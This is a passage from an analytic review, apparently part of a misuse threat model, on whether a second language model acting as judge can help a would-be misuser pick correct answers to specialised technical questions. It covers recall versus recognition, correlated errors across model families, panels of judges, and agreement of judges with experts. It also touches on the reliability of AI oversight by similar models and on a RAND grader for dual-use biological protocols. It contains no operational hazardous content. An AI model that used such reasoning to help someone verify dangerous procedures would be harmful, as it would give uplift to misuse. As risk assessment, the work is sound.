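Davidson and colleagues explain the lack of a gap on trivia differently, suggesting that the facts were so common that the models had already learned both to recall and to recognise them. This fits poorly with the accuracy figures, since even the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41.5% of the questions correctly. Their explanation could be right only if the models had learned most of the facts either thoroughly or not at all. A simpler weakness of the 2024 result is that its trivia figures come only from the one-word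 check, which was erratic on mathematics. The figures are fair evidence that filtering a model's own answers did little for factual questions, but weak evidence that models can't recognise facts. Song and colleagues go too far if their explanation means that recognition never adds anything to recall.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that models can check answers better than they can produce them. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text from the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step thinking they could not reliably answer questions about 26–34% of them. Most models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the original statement. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts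 in the original direction and 74% in reverse. The reversed questions were no harder than the others when models were given four options to choose from.

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly. Davidson and colleagues found that raising reasoning effort from low to medium left the production of facts unchanged and made GPT 5.4 readier to accept both true and false values. Both findings may hold, because Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. If thinking lets a model recall a fact on the first attempt, a judge can add less.

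### Calculations, facts and procedures

A judge should help most with calculations whose answers can be put back into the problem. On the vinegar question, a pH of 2.9 implies an acid constant of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the textbook value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ once rounding of the pH is taken into account. A pH of 1.0 would mean that no intact acid was left, which is impossible for a weak acid. The judge still has to know the acid constant to make this check. Many other calculations can't be checked this way, so the judge has to repeat the work and may repeat the mistake. The modest gains on grade-school mathematics, and the high rates at which older judges accepted wrong competition answers, suggest that models often fail to benefit from checking being easier in principle.

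A judge is useful for checking a single technical fact if the fact was common enough in its training to recognise but too rare to recall, and if one of the candidate answers is correct. It is unknown how many specialised facts meet the first condition. Calderon and colleagues found that many facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages meet it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. A figure that appears in only two or three specialist papers might not be stored at all.

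The altered values that Davidson and colleagues used may have been easier to reject than a model's own mistakes, as may the corrupted answers used to test the reward model. In another of their tests, which used the weekly American song chart, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The salt figure in the sugar question is a similar near miss, because it is a real solubility but for the wrong substance.

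Neither Song and colleagues nor Davidson and colleagues tested multi-step procedures. A recipe for growing a large sugar crystal combines calculations, such as how much sugar to add, with facts about cooling and practical details such as keeping dust out of the jar, and one fault can spoil the result. Suppose a judge checks each step of a ten-step recipe and rejects the recipe if it objects to any of them. If the judge notices 70% of faulty steps and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones, it will accept about 60% of good recipes, 19% of recipes with one fault and 6% of those with two. If one recipe in ten is good and the rest have two faults each, an accepted recipe is good 53% of the time. If the rest have only one fault each, that falls to 26%. These rates are invented and don't show how well models find mistakes in real laboratory procedures, but they illustrate how a judge could discard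 the worst attempts and still accept many failures.

Missing steps can also be hard for a judge to catch, because a recipe that omits the step of covering the jar may contain no wrong sentence. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in models reviewing lists of acceptable answers. The models noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Reviewing a word list is very different from reviewing a recipe, but noticing an omission in either requires thinking of something that isn't on the page.

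A complete checklist would help with missing steps, but models also struggle to write down everything that makes an answer acceptable. Chen and colleagues had models write tests for short programs from prose descriptions. Only 19–42% of correct programs passed, mainly because the models invented requirements that weren't in the descriptions. The same models were much better at judging individual programs. On tasks where a short rule defined the right answers, reasoning almost eliminated the gap between judging and listing. With program tests, reasoning helped only one of the two frontier models. A laboratory procedure is closer to the program tests, since no short rule separates the recipes that work from those that don't. A judge is therefore likely to help least with procedures, especially when the wrong candidates are only one step away from working.

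## Whether a second model catches what the first one missed

A model that gives a wrong answer because of a false belief will probably accept that answer when checking it. A different model may not share the belief, since its training and size differ, so it may get different questions wrong. Suppose one model, the writer, answers six questions, and each of two possible judges accepts any answer that matches its own.

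| Question | Writer's answer | Judge A's own answer | Judge B's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney (wrong) | Canberra | Sydney (wrong) |
| Hottest planet | Mercury (wrong) | Venus | Mercury (wrong) |
| Commonest gas in air | Nitrogen | Oxygen (wrong) | Nitrogen |
| Capital of Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul (wrong) | Ankara |
| Largest ocean | Pacific | Pacific | Pacific |
| Sides of a hexagon | Six | Six | Six |

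All three models get four of the six questions right. Judge A accepts only the last two answers, which are both right, so its precision is 100%. Judge B accepts all six, including the writer's two mistakes, so its precision is 67%, the same as the writer's accuracy. A judge that shared one of the writer's mistakes and made one of its own would accept four answers, three of them right.

A judge that believed Australia's capital was Melbourne would reject Sydney, but it would also reject Canberra. To accept a wrong answer, a judge that works by comparison has to make the same mistake as the writer. Its false acceptance rate is therefore:

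f = chance that the judge is wrong when the writer is wrong × chance that they then give the same wrong answer

A judge that can test an answer against the question may do better than this. Studies of shared errors usually measure only one part of the product, or mix that part with something else, so their figures are not interchangeable.

### What models gained from checking each other

The most direct evidence comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. A family is a series of related models in several sizes, such as Llama 3. The study covered 37 open-weight models, and its main comparisons used 21 that were not base models. The nine benchmarks covered grade-school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication,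 common sense, two broad sets of academic questions, and 198 of GPQA's science questions.

The main measure was verifier gain, the judge's precision minus the accuracy of a single unfiltered answer. Lu and colleagues tested how well it predicts real improvement by sampling up to ten answers per question for 144 pairings of writer and judge, stopping when the judge accepted one. Verifier gain predicted which pairings improved most, and did so better with ten attempts than with three. It can overstate the improvement, because sampling more answers does not help on questions the writer always or never gets right.

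Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from checking answers from another model family. Models that were better at answering questions did not gain more from checking themselves. Compared with weaker models, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

Differences between the writers may explain part of this trend. A strong model that checks its own work sees mostly right answers, while many of the answers from other families come from weaker models. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its verifier gain is 7 points if the writer is right 90% of the time, but 28 points if the writer is right 30% of the time. The averages over all models are less affected, because every model takes a turn as writer in each comparison.

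Lu and colleagues also tested whether judges favour answers that resemble their own. For 12 of the models, they measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Judges accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more alike. Between families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. The same pattern between families appeared when they measured similarity by the probability the judge assigned to the writer's text. However, two solutions that reach the same wrong answer tend to look alike, so similarity may partly reflect a shared mistake rather than being a separate cause of leniency.

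Lu and colleagues counted DeepSeek and Qwen models as different families, but all four DeepSeek models in the study were Qwen models that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. This classification may have made the advantage of an unrelated judge look smaller than it is.

Qwen3 and DeepSeek, two families of reasoning models, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These counts don't show whether the models found any mistakes, and the families differ in other ways too. But a comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training also supports the explanation. The training made them better at answering and at checking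 other families' answers, but they gained less from checking their own.

Verifier gains also varied by subject, and were larger for mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku than for common sense, academic and science questions. Song and colleagues had found a similar pattern for models that checked themselves, and a judge still needs the relevant facts when it is a different model. The gains from checking other models were also larger on benchmarks that were easier for models. Both patterns are bad for a misuser, whose question would probably be specialised and hard.

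The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, and none was a leading proprietary model. Today's judge models have far more knowledge, so they may gain more on science questions than the models in the study did. But the advantage of using a judge from a different model family will shrink if the strongest models increasingly make the same mistakes.

### Whether mistakes converge as models improve

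Two studies from 2025 found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

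More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers and designs. On the HuggingFace questions, having the same developer added only about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate. The random baseline is too low, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Faulty answer keys also cause two good models to be marked wrong for the same correct answer, and these cases make up a larger share of apparent mistakes as real mistakes become rarer.

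The same study used the strongest model from each developer as a judge, which marked other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that compares answers with its own marks a right answer wrong when its own is wrong. A misuser who had the strongest available model write the answers would face this problem with any weaker judge.

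Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader measure called CAPA. It starts from the chance that two models choose the same option, whether right or wrong, and subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA score of zero means two models agree no more than they would by chance. Across 130 models, CAPA between models from different developers rose with accuracy. CAPA also counts agreement on right answers, so it can rise when two models find the same questions easy, even if they share no false beliefs.

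Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer, as a misuser's judge would have to. The judges gave higher marks to models that had a higher CAPA with them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This partly reflects real differences in accuracy, and the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for those. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

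*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure for forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about real events, such as whether something would happen by a certain date. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But this measure is high for almost any group of forecasters when events are hard to predict. Two people who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently and knew nothing about the questions. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that a judge would accept another model's technical mistakes.

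The more recent *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three current models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on RewardBench, where a judge has to pick the better of two responses. The three were right 91–93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors on the same items averaged 0.56. For five small open-weight judges given the same kind of task, it was 0.20. Between the small judges and a set of six frontier judges, it was only 0.07.

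Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. Among 15 models tested on a mix of mathematics and general knowledge questions, the error correlation averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On harder academic questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Some of this overlap comes from questions with a particularly tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for that by using other models to estimate how often any two would choose the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the overlap beyond that estimate was modest. They also compressed pairs of models' texts together to measure how many patterns of wording the two models share. Pairs with the most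 different writing had about half the excess overlap of pairs with the most similar writing. Similarity of meaning in the models' answers to open-ended prompts did not clearly predict shared mistakes once accuracy was held fixed. This is a reason for caution about the link Lu and colleagues found using embeddings, although they compared solutions to the test questions themselves.

| Source | What the figure measures | Result | Value expected by chance |
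|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong option, when both models are wrong | 60% (Helm), 42.3% (HuggingFace) | 33%, 12.7% |
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement on any option, beyond chance | Rises with accuracy | 0 |
| Spiro | Correlation of forecast minus outcome | 0.77 | Depends on how predictable the events are |
| Hossain and colleagues | Correlation of being wrong, three frontier judges | 0.56 | 0 |
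| Chen | Correlation of being wrong, different families | 0.38–0.46 | 0 |
| Tieman and Markou | Same wrong answer when at least one model is wrong, beyond chance | About 0.09–0.17 | 0 |

The low figures in the last row are little reassurance to someone relying on a judge. Tieman and Markou remove the effect of tempting wrong answers because they want to know which models resemble each other, but that effect is still present when a misuser asks a model to judge an answer. If every model tends to give the same wrong value, the judge will accept it, whatever the reason.

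### When a panel of judges helps

A person could also ask several judges and accept whatever most of them accept. How much this adds depends on the correlation between their errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

As the panel grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand judges would provide only as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues point out that this number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

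Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and on choosing the more likely explanation of a short story. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. On the first set of sentences, the panel of models was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimates that the panel would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had made the same number of mistakes independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Methods that give more weight to better models recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Some of these items divide people too, so part of the shared error may come from doubtful labels.

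| Panel and task | Judges | Effective number | Panel correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 2.2 | 72.0% | Best member 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 2.4 | 77.7% | Best member 84.2% |
| Kohli, explanations | 9 | 2.5 | 88.7% | Best member 91.2% |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | Average member 92% |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and small judges mixed | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | Average member 78% |

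The last two rows, both from RewardBench, show that independence alone does not make a panel more accurate. The mixed panel had nearly three times as many effective judges as the three frontier models, but it was slightly less accurate because its small models made so many mistakes. On a second set of preference data, where the frontier models had much less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate.

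Panels sometimes beat their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, to check labels for online shopping data. The panel outperformed every individual judge, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new prompt for the same model helped less than adding a new model.

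Voting helps when most judges would reject a given wrong answer and hurts when most would accept it. Suppose a panel has nine judges chosen at random from a large pool. A wrong answer that 30% of the pool would accept wins a majority of the panel only 10% of the time, but one that 60% would accept wins a majority 73% of the time. Voting also makes the panel more likely to accept most right answers, so its effect depends on which increase is larger. Iyengar proves that, with plenty of candidates, a vote lowers precision exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right ones.

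Both outcomes occurred with real judges. On competition mathematics, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed the success rate. On GPQA's science questions, the same vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 candidates per question, it improved the success rate by 4.8 points. In the study by Lu and colleagues, there was less to gain from a single judge on science questions. Here, the panel helped on science but not on mathematics, because fewer of the wrong science answers fooled most of the judges.

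If every model gets a question wrong, a vote among their own answers can't get it right. Chen calls the share of such questions the co-failure rate. When Chen asked GPQA Diamond questions without answer options, every model in the pool was wrong on 12.7% of them. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2%, about two and a half times the share that correlations between pairs of models would predict. Average correlations can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is on the hardest questions.

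### How much independence a second model adds

Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among frontier models, which makes two judges worth about 1.3 independent ones. With Kohli's figure of 0.39, they are worth about 1.4. By this measure, a second strong model adds less than half as much as an independent judge would.

The correlation ρ also determines what share of one model's mistakes a second model would catch. If two models have the same error rate e, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is e + ρ × (1 − e). The three frontier judges were wrong about 8% of the time on RewardBench, and when one is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time. The second model catches about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. When the two agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with about 92% for one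 model alone and 99% for two independent models.

A weaker judge with more independent errors would not do much better. A small open-weight judge, wrong on 34% of items, would catch about 57% of an average frontier judge's mistakes, but it would also disagree with about a third of the frontier judge's correct verdicts. Where the two agreed, the verdict would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 89% for the frontier judge alone.

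On harder items, a second frontier model catches even less. In the second set of preference data, which covers response safety, the three frontier models were right only 71% of the time and their error correlation was 0.60. At those rates, one model would catch about 28% of another's mistakes, and two models that agreed would be right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for one model alone. Some of those mistakes may be disagreements over which response is better.

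These tasks have only two options, so two models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. A technical question has many possible wrong answers, which makes a shared mistake less likely. Suppose a judge is wrong on 72% of the questions that the writer gets wrong, as in the safety data, and gives the same wrong answer in 42% of those cases, as on the HuggingFace questions. Its false acceptance rate would be about 30%. That matches the more lenient judge in the earlier arithmetic, whose precision was 23% when one candidate in ten was right. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from unrelated tasks. It suggests that a second model could more than double a misuser's chance of picking a right answer, though about three in four of the answers it accepted would still be wrong. A real measurement would require testing the writer and the judge on the same specialised questions,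 because the number of mistakes they share can't be worked out from their separate accuracies.

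## How closely model judges agree with experts in specialised fields

Researchers usually test a judge by having experts mark the same answers and counting how often the verdicts match. In medicine and law, many of these studies report agreement above 80%, but most of the judges had a reference answer or a rubric. Agreement is much lower when a judge has neither and could not have answered the question itself.

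### What the measures mean

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It depends on how many of the answers are right. Using the earlier symbols, and assuming the expert is always correct:

raw agreement = tp + (1 − f)(1 − p)

If one answer in ten is right, a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones agrees with the expert 71% of the time. A judge that rejects everything agrees 90% of the time, although nobody could use it to choose an answer.

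Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as CAPA, by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and rescaling so that full agreement scores 1. Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept its own proportions of accepted and rejected answers but assigned those verdicts at random. The judge that rejects everything has a kappa of 0. The judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers has a kappa of 0.24, and one that accepts 5% has a kappa of 0.68. When the experts accept half of the answers, kappa equals t − f.

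Researchers often report the correlation between a judge's marks and an expert's. A judge that always gives two marks fewer than the expert has a perfect correlation but never gives the same mark. Correlation is still more useful than agreement for ranking answers, because picking the highest-scoring one requires only that the order be right.

All three measures treat the expert's verdict as the truth. If the judge and the expert share an outdated belief, they will agree on a wrong verdict. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, argue that when a judge has the same gaps in knowledge as the model it marks, agreement figures cannot distinguish accurate marking from "shared ignorance". That goes too far where the judge is compared with a competent expert, who would reject the shared mistake and so lower the agreement.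 But 13 of the 49 studies in their review involved no experts, and the other 36 had a median of three experts.

### Judges with a reference answer

A model judge that is given the correct answer mostly has to compare two texts. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that such a judge agreed with a human annotator 98–100% of the time on short factual questions.

Legal answers are longer and harder to mark. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes and agreed with human raters in 88.3% of cases. By the paper's counts, it accepted 85% of the answers the raters considered correct and 3% of those they considered incorrect. At those rates, if one answer in ten were correct, about 75% of the answers the judge accepted would be correct. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who had the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They agreed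 closely with each other (kappa 0.88), and the task did not require specialised legal expertise, according to the paper. The judge's high agreement is therefore weak evidence that it knew the law.

A reference answer helped less in medicine. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, turned multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro mark the answers of four smaller models. Medical experts marked the same answers with the same references. On 743 answers, the kappa between judge and experts was 0.649. The judge accepted 270 answers, while the experts accepted 220. These figures imply that the raw agreement was about 84%, and that the judge accepted about 85% of the answers the experts accepted and 16% of those they rejected. If one candidate answer in ten were right, about 37% of the answers the judge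 accepted would be right. That is half the legal judge's precision, even though the two judges' raw agreement differs by only about four points.

The experts agreed with each other much more closely, with a kappa of 0.921. That figure probably overstates how far the judge fell short, because it comes from a small set of control questions and Lasik and colleagues had removed one expert whose marks were out of line. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements between judge and experts and found that the judge relied more on surface overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the text. For example, an answer could contain the expected diagnosis but add something unnecessary and wrong. In a laboratory procedure, a wrong extra step could ruin the result.

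References can also make a judge too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, among 624 answers, 5 were wrongly accepted and 66 wrongly rejected, mostly where the references left out acceptable answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges with references that contradicted their beliefs, and the judges often marked by their beliefs instead.

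A single reference answer is least useful when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on news summaries using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. A judge with a correct reference summary scored 0.552, and one without a reference scored 0.565. Laboratory procedures are like summaries because two can differ in most of their steps and both work. A rubric suits them better, since it lists what any acceptable answer has to contain.

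### Judges with a rubric

The largest body of evidence on rubrics comes from healthcare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that rubrics were the most common way of instructing a judge. The table gives the results of the studies that compared judges with experts.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
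| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The lowest raw agreement, 0.66, was for classifying the match between biomedical terms as correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. Chance agreement is usually lower with four labels than with two, so this result may be better than it looks. The highest agreement was for a panel of four models that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines.

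Two judges can both match the median agreement of 83% and still differ widely in how useful they are for choosing among candidates. If half the answers in a study are right, one judge could reach 83% by accepting every right answer and 34% of the wrong ones, while another could reach it by accepting 66% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. On a question where one candidate in ten is right, about 25% of the answers the first judge accepts would be right, compared with 100% for the second.

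Agreement was lower and more varied for diagnosis and complex reasoning. Li, Akhtar and colleagues give a range of 0.82–0.93 for structured documentation, such as checking clinical notes, and 0.47–0.90 for diagnostic reasoning. Agreement on safety varied even more. In the studies Li, Li and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4o's marks for the safety of counselling responses correlated at only 0.48 with the experts' marks, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on one part of a different safety rubric.

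Physicians disagree about these cases too. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics, agreement measured by macro F1 was 0.57–0.71 between models and physicians and 0.57–0.73 between physicians. On MedHELM, another medical benchmark, a panel of models scored 0.47 for agreement with clinicians, who scored 0.43 with each other. Li, Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert disagreement limits how high a judge can score. When experts disagree, a judge's score also depends on how researchers combine the experts' marks. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

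One result in the larger review suggests that these averages may overstate agreement when a judge must choose among plausible wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. Many of a misuser's candidate answers would be nearly right, so they may resemble the altered concepts more than the originals.

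Agreement can be close to complete when the criteria are narrow. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) used a judge to mark answers about the EU's AI Act against set criteria, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled verdicts. In two of the 50 cases, the judge gave different verdicts when it repeated the marking, so a different sample could have given 96% agreement. With only 50 cases, the true rate could also be as low as about 93%. Judges can also make the same mistakes as each other even when they use a rubric. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated another judge's HealthBench errors 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

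### RAND's automated grader

*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND study of an automated grader. The researchers asked 11 language models for protocols for common laboratory techniques that someone could use to make stand-ins for biological threats. The grader then scored the protocols using rubrics the researchers had written. In preliminary tests, it matched human experts who used the same rubrics. The researchers say that firm conclusions need a more rigorous study, and that rubrics still have difficulty with matters such as the order of the steps.

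The result is useful for evaluators, who could test new models more often if they needed fewer experts. It does not show that a misuser's judge would match experts, because much of the expertise went into writing the rubric. For example, an experienced grower might write a rubric for judging recipes for a large sugar crystal, with four requirements: the syrup has to be saturated after it cools, a seed crystal has to hang clear of the glass, the jar needs a cover, and nobody should move it for a week. A judge with this list only has to check the recipe for each item, so even a missing step as small as covering the jar is easy to notice.

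A misuser could ask a model to write the rubric, but the rubric's quality would then depend on the knowledge the misuser was trying to check. Like the program tests that Chen, Chen and colleagues studied, the rubric might also contain invented requirements that could rule out the few good candidates.

Evaluators can also tolerate more mistakes than a misuser can. An evaluator who compares 11 models averages the scores of many responses, so mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, whereas a misuser acts on the judge's verdict on a single answer.

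### Judges with neither a reference nor a rubric

Studies of model judges that work without expert-written help often measure preference or quality, so their results are hard to apply to choosing an answer that works. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had a model and human experts compare research reports in pairs. The model agreed with the experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. These results don't show that the model was a better judge than the experts, because the comparison used only 10 pairs of reports and 50 human judgments, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%.

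When experts disagree, those figures are weak evidence of how accurate the judge is. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better and that each expert independently picks it 70% of the time. Two experts then agree 58% of the time, because they are both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%. A perfect judge would agree with each expert only 70% of the time. An agreement of 68% would therefore suggest a judge that is right 95% of the time, but the lower end of the confidence interval would suggest only 60%. The experts and the model may also have shared preferences unrelated to quality, in which case their agreement would be even weaker evidence of which reports were better.

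Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *ChemExplain* that GPT-5.2, as a judge, agreed very closely with eight chemists. On AC2, a chance-corrected measure, agreement was 0.919 between the judge and the experts and 0.913 among the experts. But they rated the quality of exam questions, such as whether the wrong options were plausible and whether the question needed its diagram, rather than answers written by models. The sample also included only questions the judge had already accepted, so most ratings were near the top of the scale. When 12 models tried to answer the questions, the best got 78.6% right. A model may therefore be able to recognise a well-made chemistry question without being able to tell which answer is correct.

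Results for correctness can be much worse. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gave three recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, the details of denied requests and asked them to judge explanations for the denials. The models rated 84–89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. An explanation that would have led to a successful request scored higher than one that would have led to another denial just 56–62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, two of the three models told these explanations apart very well when rating whether the changes they implied would get the request allowed. The poor result therefore partly reflects the difference between whether a reason is correct and whether it is useful as advice.

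### How much agreement falls without a reference

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of judges on questions they cannot answer. The study collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, including 160 business and finance questions that experts had written for it. Three analysts with degrees in finance or related fields marked each answer, using a reference answer that a person had written or corrected. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with the reference the analysts had used. The study also separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

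The table shows how closely four of the judges agreed with the analysts. The scores appear to be corrected for chance, since a raw agreement of 0.07 on a choice between correct and incorrect would be far worse than guessing.

| Judge | Questions | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
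| Llama 3.3 70B | Answered correctly | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | Answered correctly | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Answered wrongly | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Answered correctly | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Answered wrongly | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Taking away the human reference lowered agreement by 0.33 to 0.51 on questions the judges had answered wrongly, compared with 0.12 to 0.20 on questions they had answered correctly. Overall scores obscure much of this difference. GPT-4o scored 0.48 overall without a reference because it could answer most of the questions.

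If half the answers were right and the scores are kappas, GPT-4o's 0.21 means it accepted right answers only 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A judge that accepted 80% of right answers would then accept 59% of wrong ones. If one candidate in ten were right, its precision would be 13%, hardly better than a random pick. The same calculation gives about 41% with the human reference.

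References that the judges wrote themselves were a poor substitute. On questions the judges had got wrong, these references raised agreement by 0.03 to 0.13 for three judges and lowered it for the fourth. The study also found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for an older benchmark were wrong or inconsistent. With good references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o did with references written by models.

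The analysts had also used the human references, so part of the gain from giving those references to the judges may come from both using the same answers to mark. The GPT-4o figure of 0.21 is uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction. All the judges are old models. Current models could answer many of the finance questions that these got wrong, and would judge answers to them better. But a misuser most needs a judge on questions that strong models usually get wrong, and a more capable judge may still do badly on those.

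In newer tests, Kumar and colleagues also changed only the material given to the judge. On questions with a single right answer, a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with only the source material for the answer, and 0.645 with neither. If the judge had the same error rate on right and wrong answers, and one candidate in ten was right, then 56% of the answers it accepted would be right when it had the reference, 39% when it had only the source material, and 17% when it had neither.

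The middle figure matters because a misuser with no reference answer may still have access to published papers. But the judges in these tests had the passage that settled the question, and a novice may not know which document contains it. In another test, a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per sound answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Paying for a better judge did not make up for a missing source. The most expensive of three judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but on a benchmark of claims that annotators had checked against documents, the best judge without the source scored 0.587 and the worst with it scored 0.775.

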